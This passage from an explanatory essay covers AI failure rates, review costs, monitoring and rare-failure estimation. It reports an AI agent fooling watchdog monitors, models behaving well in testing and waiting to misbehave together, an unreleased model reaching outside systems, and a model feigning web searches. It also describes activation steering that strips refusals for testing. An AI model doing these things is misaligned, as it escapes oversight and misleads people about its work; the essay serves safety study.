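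In the invoice example, suppose the bank let the operator recall a wrong payment for $20. The break-even failure rate would rise from 1% to 33%. At a failure rate of 2%, the program would be worth $9.40 per invoice without review and $6.76 with it, so the operator could drop the reviewer without making the program more reliable.

Being able to undo a failure only helps if someone notices it in time. A programmer can restore a file on the day the assistant damages it, but a wrong figure in a report is much harder to take back once other people have based decisions on it.

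### Declining to answer

A system that can tell when it is likely to be wrong can leave those cases to someone else. If its probability of being right is $p$, answering is worth $pb - (1-p)c$ on average. If declining costs nothing, the system should answer only when

$$p \ge \frac{c}{b+c}$$

For the invoice program, that means 99% confidence. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies the same rule to systems that search a set of documents before answering. These systems get one point for a right answer, lose four for a wrong one and get nothing for declining, so answering raises their expected score only if they are more than 80% confident.

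Most tests of language models have no penalty for wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this rewards guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 questions out of 100 and has a one in ten chance of guessing each of the others correctly. At one point per correct answer, it scores 73 on average if it guesses and 70 if it declines to answer the questions it doesn't know. With a four-point penalty for each wrong answer, it would score −35 on average if it guessed and still score 70 if it declined.

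Unless they are told how confident to be before answering, models may answer far too readily when errors do serious harm. According to *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B usually declined only when its confidence was below about 39%. That threshold would make sense if a wrong answer did about 0.6 times as much harm as a right answer did good. Gemma declined more often when its instructions set a higher threshold, so operators can at least partly correct this tendency.

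Declining more often reduces errors but leaves more work undone. Chow, who introduced the idea in the 1970s, set the threshold from costs, as above. *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019) says that El-Yaniv and Wiener later objected that the cost of declining is often hard to quantify. They studied the trade-off between the error rate and coverage, the share of cases that the system answers. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Geifman and El-Yaniv applied this to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They could guarantee, with 99.9% probability, that the classifier's five best guesses left out the correct label in at most 2% of the cases it answered, but it had to decline about 40% of the photographs. A 2% error rate would still be too high for the invoice program, which needs less than 1% if nobody reviews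 its work.

### Handing over to a simpler system

A car or an aircraft can't just stop acting in the middle of a manoeuvre, so it needs a backup that can take over. One such design is called the Simplex architecture. In the version that *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes, a monitor checks a main controller that nobody has fully verified. When the system is about to cross a safety limit, the monitor switches control to a simple, verified backup, such as the safe-stop system that Zhao and colleagues suggest for driverless cars. The backup may perform the task badly or abandon it, but it avoids the accident.

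The monitor has to switch to the backup early enough for the backup to succeed. A car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared takes 75 metres to stop. If the monitor switches only when an obstacle is 60 metres away, the car will hit it even if the braking system works exactly as verified. Switching much earlier avoids this but interrupts more journeys that would have ended safely.

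*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that even the backup controller need not be verified in advance if the system makes suitable checks while it runs. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft. The networks occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the run-time checks provably prevented collisions. The proof applies to a mathematical model of the aircraft, and the case study did not involve real flights.

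*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this kind of design when engineers can't verify a complete learned system. They then have much less to prove, but they still have to specify the danger precisely for the monitor, which is easier for a collision than for bad advice.

### Fault tolerance in safety cases

Developers of advanced AI face a harder version of the problem, because a rare failure could be catastrophic and testing can't rule it out. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) considers how a developer could still argue that such a system is safe enough to deploy. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting.

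Clymer and colleagues see no way to show that every copy of an AI system will always behave safely, so they look for arrangements in which one copy can misbehave without causing a catastrophe. They compare this with a car whose brake cable snaps too rarely to fail in testing, but often enough that some cable will snap once many cars are on the road. The designer can fit independent brakes to each wheel so that the driver can still stop when one fails.

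One proposal for AI is to have other models, called watchdogs, examine an agent's actions. In one version, three models have to misbehave at once to cause a catastrophe. If each misbehaved independently once in 1,000 actions, all three would misbehave together once in a billion. Developers could support such a claim by measuring how often each model misbehaves alone, which happens often enough to observe. They could also expand use in stages and watch for increases in that rate.

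The multiplication is wrong if the models fail together, so developers would have to list the possible causes of joint failure and argue that each is unlikely. One cause is similar training data, which could give the models the same mistakes. Another is an agent that fools all the watchdogs. The models might also behave well during testing and wait for a chance to misbehave together. Clymer and colleagues admit that nobody can be sure such a list is complete, and they call the watchdog example "particularly dubious" because the agent and the watchdogs share many inputs.

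Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise this literature from the standpoint of traditional safety engineering. They argue that a safety case should begin with design and continue until a system is retired, while AI developers tend to write one just before deployment. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests are only part of the evidence. The criticism is partly unfair to Clymer and colleagues, who call for continued monitoring after release, but their framework does concentrate on the decision to deploy. The criticism gives developers more reason to plan for fault tolerance early, since separating the training data of an agent and its watchdogs is much harder once the models exist.

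### When a failure is irreversible

The value formula averages over many tasks, so it assumes that later successes can make up for earlier failures. That is reasonable for invoices, but not when one failure could bankrupt the operator or kill people, because there may be no later successes and no amount of money compensates for the deaths.

Even if you put a price on such a failure, the formula gives little practical help. Suppose each success is worth $10 and a failure costs $10 billion. The break-even failure rate is then one in a billion, which takes three billion trials without a failure to support. A $3 review that catches 90% of failures raises the break-even rate only to seven in a billion. The operator still needs a failure rate too low for anyone to measure, and the $10 billion is itself a guess if the failure has never happened.

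Clymer and colleagues recommend setting a lower acceptable probability for more severe outcomes, as aviation regulators do with a grid of five levels of likelihood and five of severity. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) similarly advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though the company has automated the review of most other actions.

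### Reviewers who stop noticing

People get worse at finding failures as failures become rarer. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for a target in a series of images. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, and that researchers have had trouble reducing it.

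Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that when targets are rare, people can mostly still tell them from other objects but demand more evidence before reporting one. Telling people after each image whether they were right can make this worse, because they nearly always learn that there was nothing to find.

Another problem is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

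| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers invented the suggestions, and a system that is wrong 30% of the time would be a poor one, so the figures don't apply directly to hospitals. But they show that a reviewer who would have judged a case correctly alone may misjudge it after seeing a wrong answer.

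How hospitals use AI can affect both problems. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* describes arrangements in which the AI replaces one of two radiologists, sorts the mammograms by likely risk, or advises the radiologist directly. Sorting gives some radiologists lists with more cancers, which may change how readily they report one. Advising radiologists directly exposes them most to automation bias.

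Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers approve or reject each command in a Claude Code session, and inserted one clearly dangerous command into each session. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and its success rate did not depend on the length of the session. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects. In ordinary use, though, people approve 97% of requests to run commands.

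With $d = 0.136$ and a failure rate of 2%, reviewing the invoice program's work prevents an average loss of only $2.72 per invoice, less than the $3 the review costs. Review would cost less if the reviewer approved invoices without reading them, but even free review would leave the program losing $7.48 per invoice. An operator who assumes that $d$ stays at 0.9 as the program improves would not anticipate this loss.

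Operators can measure $d$ by planting known failures among the outputs. This may also keep reviewers alert. Caruso and colleagues report that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report targets afterwards. Automated checkers don't get tired, but they do make mistakes. In an earlier test, Anthropic's checker missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude Code had attempted in real sessions. An automated checker may also fail on the same cases as the system it checks.

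### When someone else pays

The formula gives the right answer for society only if $c$ includes everyone's losses. Suppose that a wrong payment still costs $1,000, but the operator bears only $100 and its customers and suppliers bear the rest. At a failure rate of 2%, the operator gains $7.80 per invoice without review, while everyone else loses $18.

Review would now save the operator money only if the failure rate were above 3.3%, so at 2% the operator has no financial reason to pay for it. Yet review would still prevent $18 in total losses per invoice, at a cost of $3. Lijo notes that the person who pays for a missed error is often not the one who decided how much to check. Making the operator liable for the full $1,000 would give it a reason to review, if the people harmed could trace the loss and prove its cause.

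A failure can harm people outside the company even before a system is on sale. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to outside systems during internal tests. OpenAI tightened its controls and paused its largest planned training run of that kind. The owners of those systems had no say in how much OpenAI spent on containment before the test.

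## Can a failure rate be estimated before any failure is seen?

By the rule of three, 1,000 tests without a failure support an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate. The true rate could be one in 1,000 or one in a billion, and the tests give almost no information about which is closer. The difference matters to anyone deciding how much to spend on review or backup systems.

Estimating a failure rate before any failure is seen takes an enormous number of tests if the estimate uses only the count of passes and failures. Some methods need far fewer tests because they use other information about the system, but each depends on an assumption that plain sampling doesn't need.

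| Method | What testers observe | What they have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Failures under conditions altered to make them common | The altered conditions produce every important kind of failure |
| Extrapolation from the tail | How likely each test case is to end in failure | The pattern among the worst cases continues beyond the test |
| Estimation from a network's internals | The values inside the network on ordinary inputs | A statistical description of those values still holds where nobody has observed any |

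### Importance sampling

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$, and testers estimate $p$ by dividing the number of failures by the number of trials, $n$. The relative error of the estimate, meaning its standard deviation divided by $p$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

Estimating a failure rate with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures, however rare they are. At a failure rate of $p$, the expected number of failures in $n$ trials is $np$, so when $p = 10^{-4}$ the estimate takes about a million trials.

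Importance sampling collects the failures sooner by drawing trials from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which failures are common. The testers then give each failure a weight to correct for the change. If $Op(x)$ is the probability of case $x$ in real use, $q(x)$ is its probability under the proposal, and $I(x)$ is 1 when the system fails and 0 otherwise, then

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_x Op(x)\,I(x) = \sum_x q(x)\left[\frac{Op(x)}{q(x)}\,I(x)\right]$$

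The right-hand side is the average of the bracket over cases drawn from the proposal. The two sums are equal as long as $q(x)$ is above zero wherever the system can fail in use.

With an ideal proposal, half of the trials might fail, and each failure would have the same weight of $2 \times 10^{-4}$. Out of 100 trials, about 50 would fail, give or take 5, so the estimate would be $10^{-4}$ with an error of 10%. Plain sampling needs 10,000 times as many trials for the same error. But an ideal proposal makes every failure more likely by the same factor, so testers could build one only if they already knew where all the failures were.

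A cruder proposal can still save many trials. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car meets ice on one trip in 1,000, and that its braking software fails on a tenth of icy trips and never on others. The failure rate is again $10^{-4}$. If testers make half of their simulated trips icy, each failure on ice gets a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$. About one trial in 20 then ends in failure, and reaching a relative error of 10% takes 1,900 trials.

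### Unsafe copies of a language model

A language model chooses its words at random, so testers can change how its outputs are sampled instead of changing its inputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a model will give a harmful answer to a particular request, using a less safe version of the same model as the proposal distribution from which answers are sampled.

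They make the unsafe version of the model by activation steering, which changes the numbers (activations) that a network passes from one layer to the next. They average these activations over a set of harmful requests and over a set of harmless ones. The difference between the averages gives a direction associated with refusing, and removing part of it makes the model refuse less. If they remove too much, the unsafe version gives answers that the original almost never would, and the estimate becomes erratic. They therefore blend the two models' word probabilities, or let the original take over after the first few words, and use a trial run to choose the best combination.

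The weights are easy to calculate, because a model assigns a probability to every word it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. If an answer has a probability of one in a million under the original model and one in 1,000 under the unsafe one, its weight is 0.001.

Angell and colleagues tested the method on 313 harmful requests and five small models with public parameters. For most requests, 1,000 answers from the unsafe version gave about the same estimate as 10,000 from the original. Overall, they report that the method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that it estimated probabilities of around $10^{-4}$ from 500 samples.

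That check is weakest for the rarest failures. If the true probability is $10^{-5}$, then 10,000 plain samples will contain no harmful answer about 90% of the time, and Angell and colleagues left requests with no harmful samples out of the comparison. The rest of the time, plain sampling gives an estimate of at least $10^{-4}$, ten times the true value. Some of their published estimates are as low as $5 \times 10^{-12}$, and the experiment doesn't confirm figures that small. The method also requires access to a model's parameters, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models.

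The table shows the share of requests that drew a harmful answer when each model gave one answer, always choosing the most likely next word, and when it gave the 10,000 plain random samples.

| Model | One answer | At least one of 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

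Someone who kept asking Llama-3.1-8B would eventually have got a harmful answer to nearly three-quarters of the test requests, but a benchmark that takes one answer per request would rate the model as very safe.

These figures depend on the accuracy of another language model, which judged the answers. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to have drawn a harmful answer even if none had. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests a lower error rate. If the judge was equally likely to make such errors on every request, it can't have wrongly flagged more than about one in 50,000 of Olmo's answers, or more requests would have been flagged. It could still have been less accurate on the other models' answers.

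### Rewording the request

The estimates also depend on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude.

When a request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million. The estimate was 19% for the worst of the request's 25 versions, which asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread". The low figure for the original wording is among the estimates that nobody has checked. The high figures are easier to trust, because plain sampling from the most dangerous rewordings quickly produced harmful answers.

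A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be a poor estimate for the request. If people used all 25 versions equally often, Phi-4 would give a harmful answer at least 0.76% of the time, because the worst version alone contributes that much. This is about 8,000 times the estimate for the original wording. Testers need a sample of the wordings people use that includes the few that account for most of the risk.

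### Simulated traffic

Driving simulators suit importance sampling because testers control the other traffic. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres at chosen moments and to drive normally the rest of the time. They used records of ordinary driving to estimate how likely each manoeuvre was, and calculated the importance weights from those probabilities. Because most driving is uneventful, they kept only the critical moments in the training data.

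They then put a real automated car on test tracks, surrounded it with virtual traffic, and reported that this evaluated the car 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would. A speed-up of that size would cut RAND's 275 million miles to between 2,750 and 275,000, provided that the virtual traffic caused fatal crashes in the right proportions, which is hard to ensure. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the records suggest, the estimated rate of crashes from cutting in will be half of what it should be. The estimate will also leave out any crash caused by something the virtual traffic never does.

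Testers can also build the proposal during testing. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues fit a statistical model that predicts which conditions will make a system fail. They run the next tests where its predictions are uncertain, at the predicted boundary between success and failure, and where it predicts failures. They then use importance sampling to turn the predictions into a failure probability. One of their examples was a neural network that detects runways for an approaching aircraft. The approach works best when a few numbers describe the conditions, because a few tests give the model little information about a large space. The failure predictor in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* can also supply a proposal.

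### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Importance sampling needs some failures, even if they happen under altered conditions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, extrapolates from tests that may have produced no failures.

Estimates made before any failure is seen rely on a query's elicitation probability, the probability that one randomly drawn answer to that query shows the behaviour in question. This probability can be above zero even if the model refused the query every time in testing. For a specific harmful sentence, testers can calculate it without waiting for the model to write the sentence, by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to the sentence's words. They can therefore rank queries by danger even when every answer they have seen was harmless.

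Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. It is roughly what you would expect of the worst query among $n$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a hundred-year flood from a shorter record, suggests that for large $n$

$$-\ln\bigl(-\ln Q(n)\bigr) = \alpha + \beta \ln n$$

Jones and colleagues call the left-hand side the elicitation score. They estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to larger values of $n$.

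In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$, and the worst in 1,000 has one of $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, and the straight line implies that it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in queries.

| Queries | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
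| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |

The forecast is sensitive to the few points it is based on. If the exponent at 1,000 queries were 4.5 instead of 4, the forecast for 100,000 would be nearly six times lower.

To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000, using two versions of Claude and their base models. Across these settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Of the misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within that range.

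The errors in the worst-query forecasts were much larger, averaging 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, so they usually erred on the side of caution. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

A deployment can also be risky when the risk from each query is low. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 50,000, the chance that at least one produces the harmful answer is 86%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when they started from 1,000 queries.

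The main experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which misses every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and counted any that contained a telltale keyword. The forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query's probability of producing such an answer would exceed one half.

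Angell and colleagues can estimate the probability of any harmful answer with less computation by using their unsafe models. They used their estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But they divided the requests at random, so most of the 70% closely resembled requests in the first group. A new kind of request would be a harder test.

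### Estimates from inside the network

For some failures, even a good search may find no example. Wu and Hilton (2024) asked in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* whether a network's activations could be used to estimate how likely such a failure is.

The experiments used very small language models of one, two and four layers. For each of eight artificial kinds of text, the task was to estimate how often a random input would make a given word the model's top choice. To find the true probabilities, each model was run on 4.3 billion inputs of each kind, and only words with measured rates between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ were kept. These measurements are very accurate at the top of that range but rough at the bottom, where a word with a rate of $10^{-9}$ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, giving a relative error of about 50%. Each estimation method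 could use only 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to find most of these words even once.

Their main method of this kind records the activations just before the model chooses a word and splits each set into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and counts how many would produce the word in question. Suppose the word appears only when both parts are unusual, and each part is unusual in one run in 30,000. The real runs will contain about two examples of each unusual part, but almost certainly none with both. The artificial combinations will include about five with both, giving an estimate of about $10^{-9}$.

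This is correct only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent. For example, if one part is unusual only when the other is ordinary, the word never appears, but the estimate is still $10^{-9}$.

Importance sampling did better than this method in the experiments, and both did better than plain sampling. But Wu and Hilton describe a case in which searching for examples is practically impossible, because the input must have a particular hash. Estimating how often that hash occurs is still easy, since hashes behave like random numbers. If a model misbehaved only on certain hashes, as in Redwood's hypothetical example, someone who found the hash calculation inside it could estimate the failure rate without finding an input that triggers a failure.

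Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, re-examined the same models and words. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities before scoring them, which nobody could do for a real system. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often estimated exactly zero for the rarest words because it had found no input that produced them. The pairing method's estimates were too high, and the error was worst for the rarest words.

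Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. In a simplified version, the tester starts with 1,000 sets of activations and keeps the 100 that come closest to producing the word. The tester copies these until there are 1,000 again, makes small random changes to the copies, rejecting any change that leaves a copy further from producing the word than the worst of the 100, and repeats. If each round keeps one in ten and all the sets kept in the ninth round produce the word, the estimate is $10^{-9}$. The random changes have to follow the distribution of activations that real inputs produce, which Parulekar and Liu approximate with a formula fitted to a sample.

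Their estimates were centred closer to the truth than those of the pairing method, but varied more from word to word. Some were far too low because the formula fitted the rarest activations badly. The better method depends on how much harm each kind of error does. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, the pairing method did better because its errors were mostly overestimates.

All of these results concern single words in models with at most four layers. Parulekar and Liu also mention work by Wu and colleagues (2026) that estimates rare outputs without running the network on any samples, but only for simple, untrained networks with random parameters. It is still unknown whether any of these methods would work for estimating how often a large model gives harmful advice.

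### Failures missing from the sample

The greatest danger is a kind of failure that the sample doesn't contain. The braking software that fails on a tenth of icy trips might also fail on one in 10,000 other trips, for a reason nobody has thought of. Its true failure rate would then be $2 \times 10^{-4}$. Of the 1,900 simulated trips, 950 are not icy, and there is a 91% chance that the software would fail on none of these.

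The testers would then report a rate of about $10^{-4}$ with an error of 10%, although the true rate is twice as high. If one of the 950 trips failed, its weight would be about 2, a thousand times the weight of a failure on ice, and the estimate would jump to about six times the true rate. Importance sampling is unbiased, meaning its estimates are right on average over many repetitions. Here that average combines frequent underestimates with an occasional large overestimate, so a tester who runs the study once, as is usual, will probably underestimate the rate.

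Extrapolation has the same problem. Suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to a type that draws a harmful answer half the time, and all other queries are almost perfectly safe. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of including none of the dangerous type. If it includes none, the line through the ten highest scores describes only the safe queries, but a deployment of 90,000 queries will include about nine dangerous ones.

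Testers can reduce the problem by building several proposals in different ways and checking whether the estimates agree. They can also keep a share of ordinary samples, as Angell and colleagues do when they blend the unsafe model with the original. But if a certain kind of failure shows up only in ordinary samples, the rule of three again limits what the test can show about it.

### Scoring forecasts against real use

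The most convincing evidence would be forecasts that developers published before releasing a model and then compared with what happened. OpenAI has done something close to this. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes taking users' conversations with an earlier model, removing the model's last reply, and having the new model write a replacement. An automated judge then counted how often the new replies showed each of 20 kinds of bad behaviour.

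OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 over three releases. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its predictions before looking at the data from real use, but it had changed the procedure after the model's release, so the predictions were not strictly forecasts made in advance. The team analysed the other two releases only afterwards.

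The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation software and the software that serves real users. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

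The forecasts were also compared with the simple assumption that each behaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. They were more accurate than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but no better overall. Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they were more accurate in 8 of 11 categories. Developers most need forecasts for these larger changes, although nobody knows in advance where they will occur.

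This is still plain sampling, from an unusually realistic set of inputs. In a related test with about 100,000 public conversations, OpenAI noted that a behaviour needs a true rate of roughly 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once, which follows from the rule of three. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The results show that a developer can predict moderate failure rates and check the predictions, but they don't test any method for estimating the rates of failures too rare to appear in the sample.

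Williams and colleagues suggest extending the simulation by oversampling conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting for the oversampling. This would be importance sampling, and a developer could use it to forecast behaviours that had never appeared in an ordinary sample. If the forecast for one such behaviour was one in ten million messages, a billion messages after release should contain about 100 cases, enough to measure the true rate to within about 20%. A judge that wrongly flagged one message in 100,000 would also produce 10,000 false alarms, but people could read all of those. They could not read the other billion messages to find cases the judge had missed, so the developer would have to measure the judge's miss rate separately, for example by planting known cases.

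One success would prove little, since a forecast can be right by luck. A fair test would cover many behaviours, count underestimates separately, and compare the results with the previous model's rates, as Williams and colleagues did. It would also need to include behaviours the forecasters did not help choose, because their proposals are most likely to cover the kinds of failure they think of.

Developers can't build such a record for the worst failures. At a failure rate of $10^{-10}$, the first failure takes ten billion uses on average to appear, and if it is a catastrophe, waiting for it defeats the purpose of the forecast. Developers would have to build the record from milder, more common failures, and relying on it would mean assuming that catastrophic failures arise in much the same ways.

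## Does a failure rate measured in testing hold in use?

A measured failure rate applies to one version of a system and the mix of inputs used to test it. Even an accurate figure can stop applying if people start using the system in new situations, an attacker chooses the inputs, or the developer replaces the system with a newer version. A language model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently from how it does in use.

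### New situations

Engineers usually state the conditions under which a system should work. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, builds these into a formal requirement. Let $A(i)$ mean that input $i$ meets the conditions, for example that the road is free of snow, and let $G(i)$ mean that the system's output for that input is acceptable. If $P(i)$ is the probability of the input in use, the system is safe enough when

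$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,A(i)\,\wedge\,G(i)} P(i)}{\sum_{i:\,A(i)} P(i)} \ge AC$$

where $AC$ is the acceptance criterion, such as 0.9999. The left-hand side is the probability that the system handles an input correctly, given that the input meets the conditions. Snow doesn't count for or against the car, so someone also has to keep it off snowy roads.

Burton argues that nobody can calculate the left-hand side for a driverless car, because nobody can ever fully characterise $P$, and the mix of cases in a test can only approximate it. He doesn't prove this, but it is hard to dispute, because traffic contains too many combinations of events to list and their frequencies change from year to year.

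How much this matters depends on the rate that the developer wants to claim. Let $\delta$ be the share of test cases you would have to replace to turn the test mix into the real one. At worst, the system fails on every replacement, so

$$P_{\text{use}}(\text{failure}) \le P_{\text{test}}(\text{failure}) + \delta$$

Suppose that $\delta$ is 1%. A system that fails on 5% of test cases can then fail on at most 6% of real ones, an increase few users would notice. But a system that fails on one test case in a million could fail on 1% of real ones, a rate 10,000 times higher. Most new situations will not cause a failure, but a tester who has no separate reason to expect the system to handle them can claim a failure rate of one in a million only by knowing the mix of inputs to about one part in a million.

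A single unusual combination of inputs can make a program fail more often in use than it did when its failure rate was measured. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes critical programs with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. In that mode the program produces data for engineers and routinely fails at its normal job. The supplier's operating records usually leave this mode out. If the combination occurs once in 10,000 uses at a customer's plant, the program will fail at least that often there, even if it ran for years elsewhere without failing.

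A program may depend on a condition that nobody knows about. In another of their cases, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. A long record of use in places with good reception could not have revealed this dependence, and no one would have thought to list reception among the program's operating conditions.

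### Inputs chosen by an attacker

Ladkin and Littlewood point out that a malicious insider who knew how to trigger the maintenance mode could keep the program out of action almost continuously. The combination that triggers it might occur once in a billion inputs in ordinary use, but the failure rate during the attack would be close to 100%.

Most systems face a mixture of ordinary users and attackers. If a share $a$ of uses are attacks, and each succeeds with probability $s$, the overall failure rate is

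$$(1-a)\,p + a\,s$$

where $p$ is the failure rate in ordinary use. Take $p = 10^{-6}$, one attack per 1,000 uses and a success rate of 10%. The overall rate is about $10^{-4}$, a hundred times the ordinary rate, and almost all of it comes from attacks. Making the system more reliable for ordinary users would hardly change it.

After release, $a$ can rise because more people attack a system once it controls something valuable, and $s$ can rise because attackers adapt to its defences, as the Go adversaries did. Testers can measure $s$ only for the attackers available during testing.

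### Updates and the "proven in use" rules

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, lets engineers use a program's operating record as evidence of its reliability. An associated project set out to define when they may call software "proven in use". Ladkin and Littlewood list the conditions such a record must meet for the statistics to be valid. The table compares the main conditions with the situation of a newly retrained language model.

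| Condition | Retrained language model |
|---|---|
| The future input distribution is identical to the recorded one | Unlikely, because people use a new model for new tasks |
| The record includes every failure and no false alarms | No, because many wrong answers go unnoticed |
| The probability of failure stays constant | No, because retraining changes it by an unknown amount |
| Nothing left over from one run affects the next | Yes, if every conversation starts afresh |
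| No unnoticed feature of the surroundings affects the result | Hard to show for a model that uses search engines and other tools |

Ladkin and Littlewood also require the program to be deterministic, which most language models aren't. This is a smaller obstacle than the others, because the statistics still apply to a system with internal randomness as long as the probability of failure is constant and the runs are independent.

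Read strictly, these conditions would disqualify most conventional software too. Ladkin and Littlewood imagine a customer whose logs cover 100 million hours in which an operating system never failed at a particular function. The rule of three would put the failure rate below $3\times10^{-8}$ per hour. But one run includes every input from start-up to shutdown, with its timing, and that sequence will probably never occur again. Ladkin and Littlewood cannot see how anyone could show that the next customer's inputs will have the same distribution.

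A failure rate measured in testing might hold well enough in use to support a modest claim if the model is frozen and its job is narrow, such as reading postcodes on envelopes. A retrained model has no recorded hours of its own, so its developer can use the old model's record only by arguing that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues make this extra assumption in their calculations for driverless cars.

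Data from OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT suggest how far that assumption can fail. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of bad behaviour, and the rates of eleven rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. "Calculator hacking", the pretended web search that OpenAI later forecast badly, first appeared with GPT-5.1, so a clean record for earlier models would not have predicted it.

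Rates also changed while the same model stayed in service. For the typical behaviour, they varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI may have caused some of this variation by changing the instructions it gives a model before each conversation. An operator can therefore invalidate a model's previously measured rates without retraining it.

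### Incompetence and unintended goals

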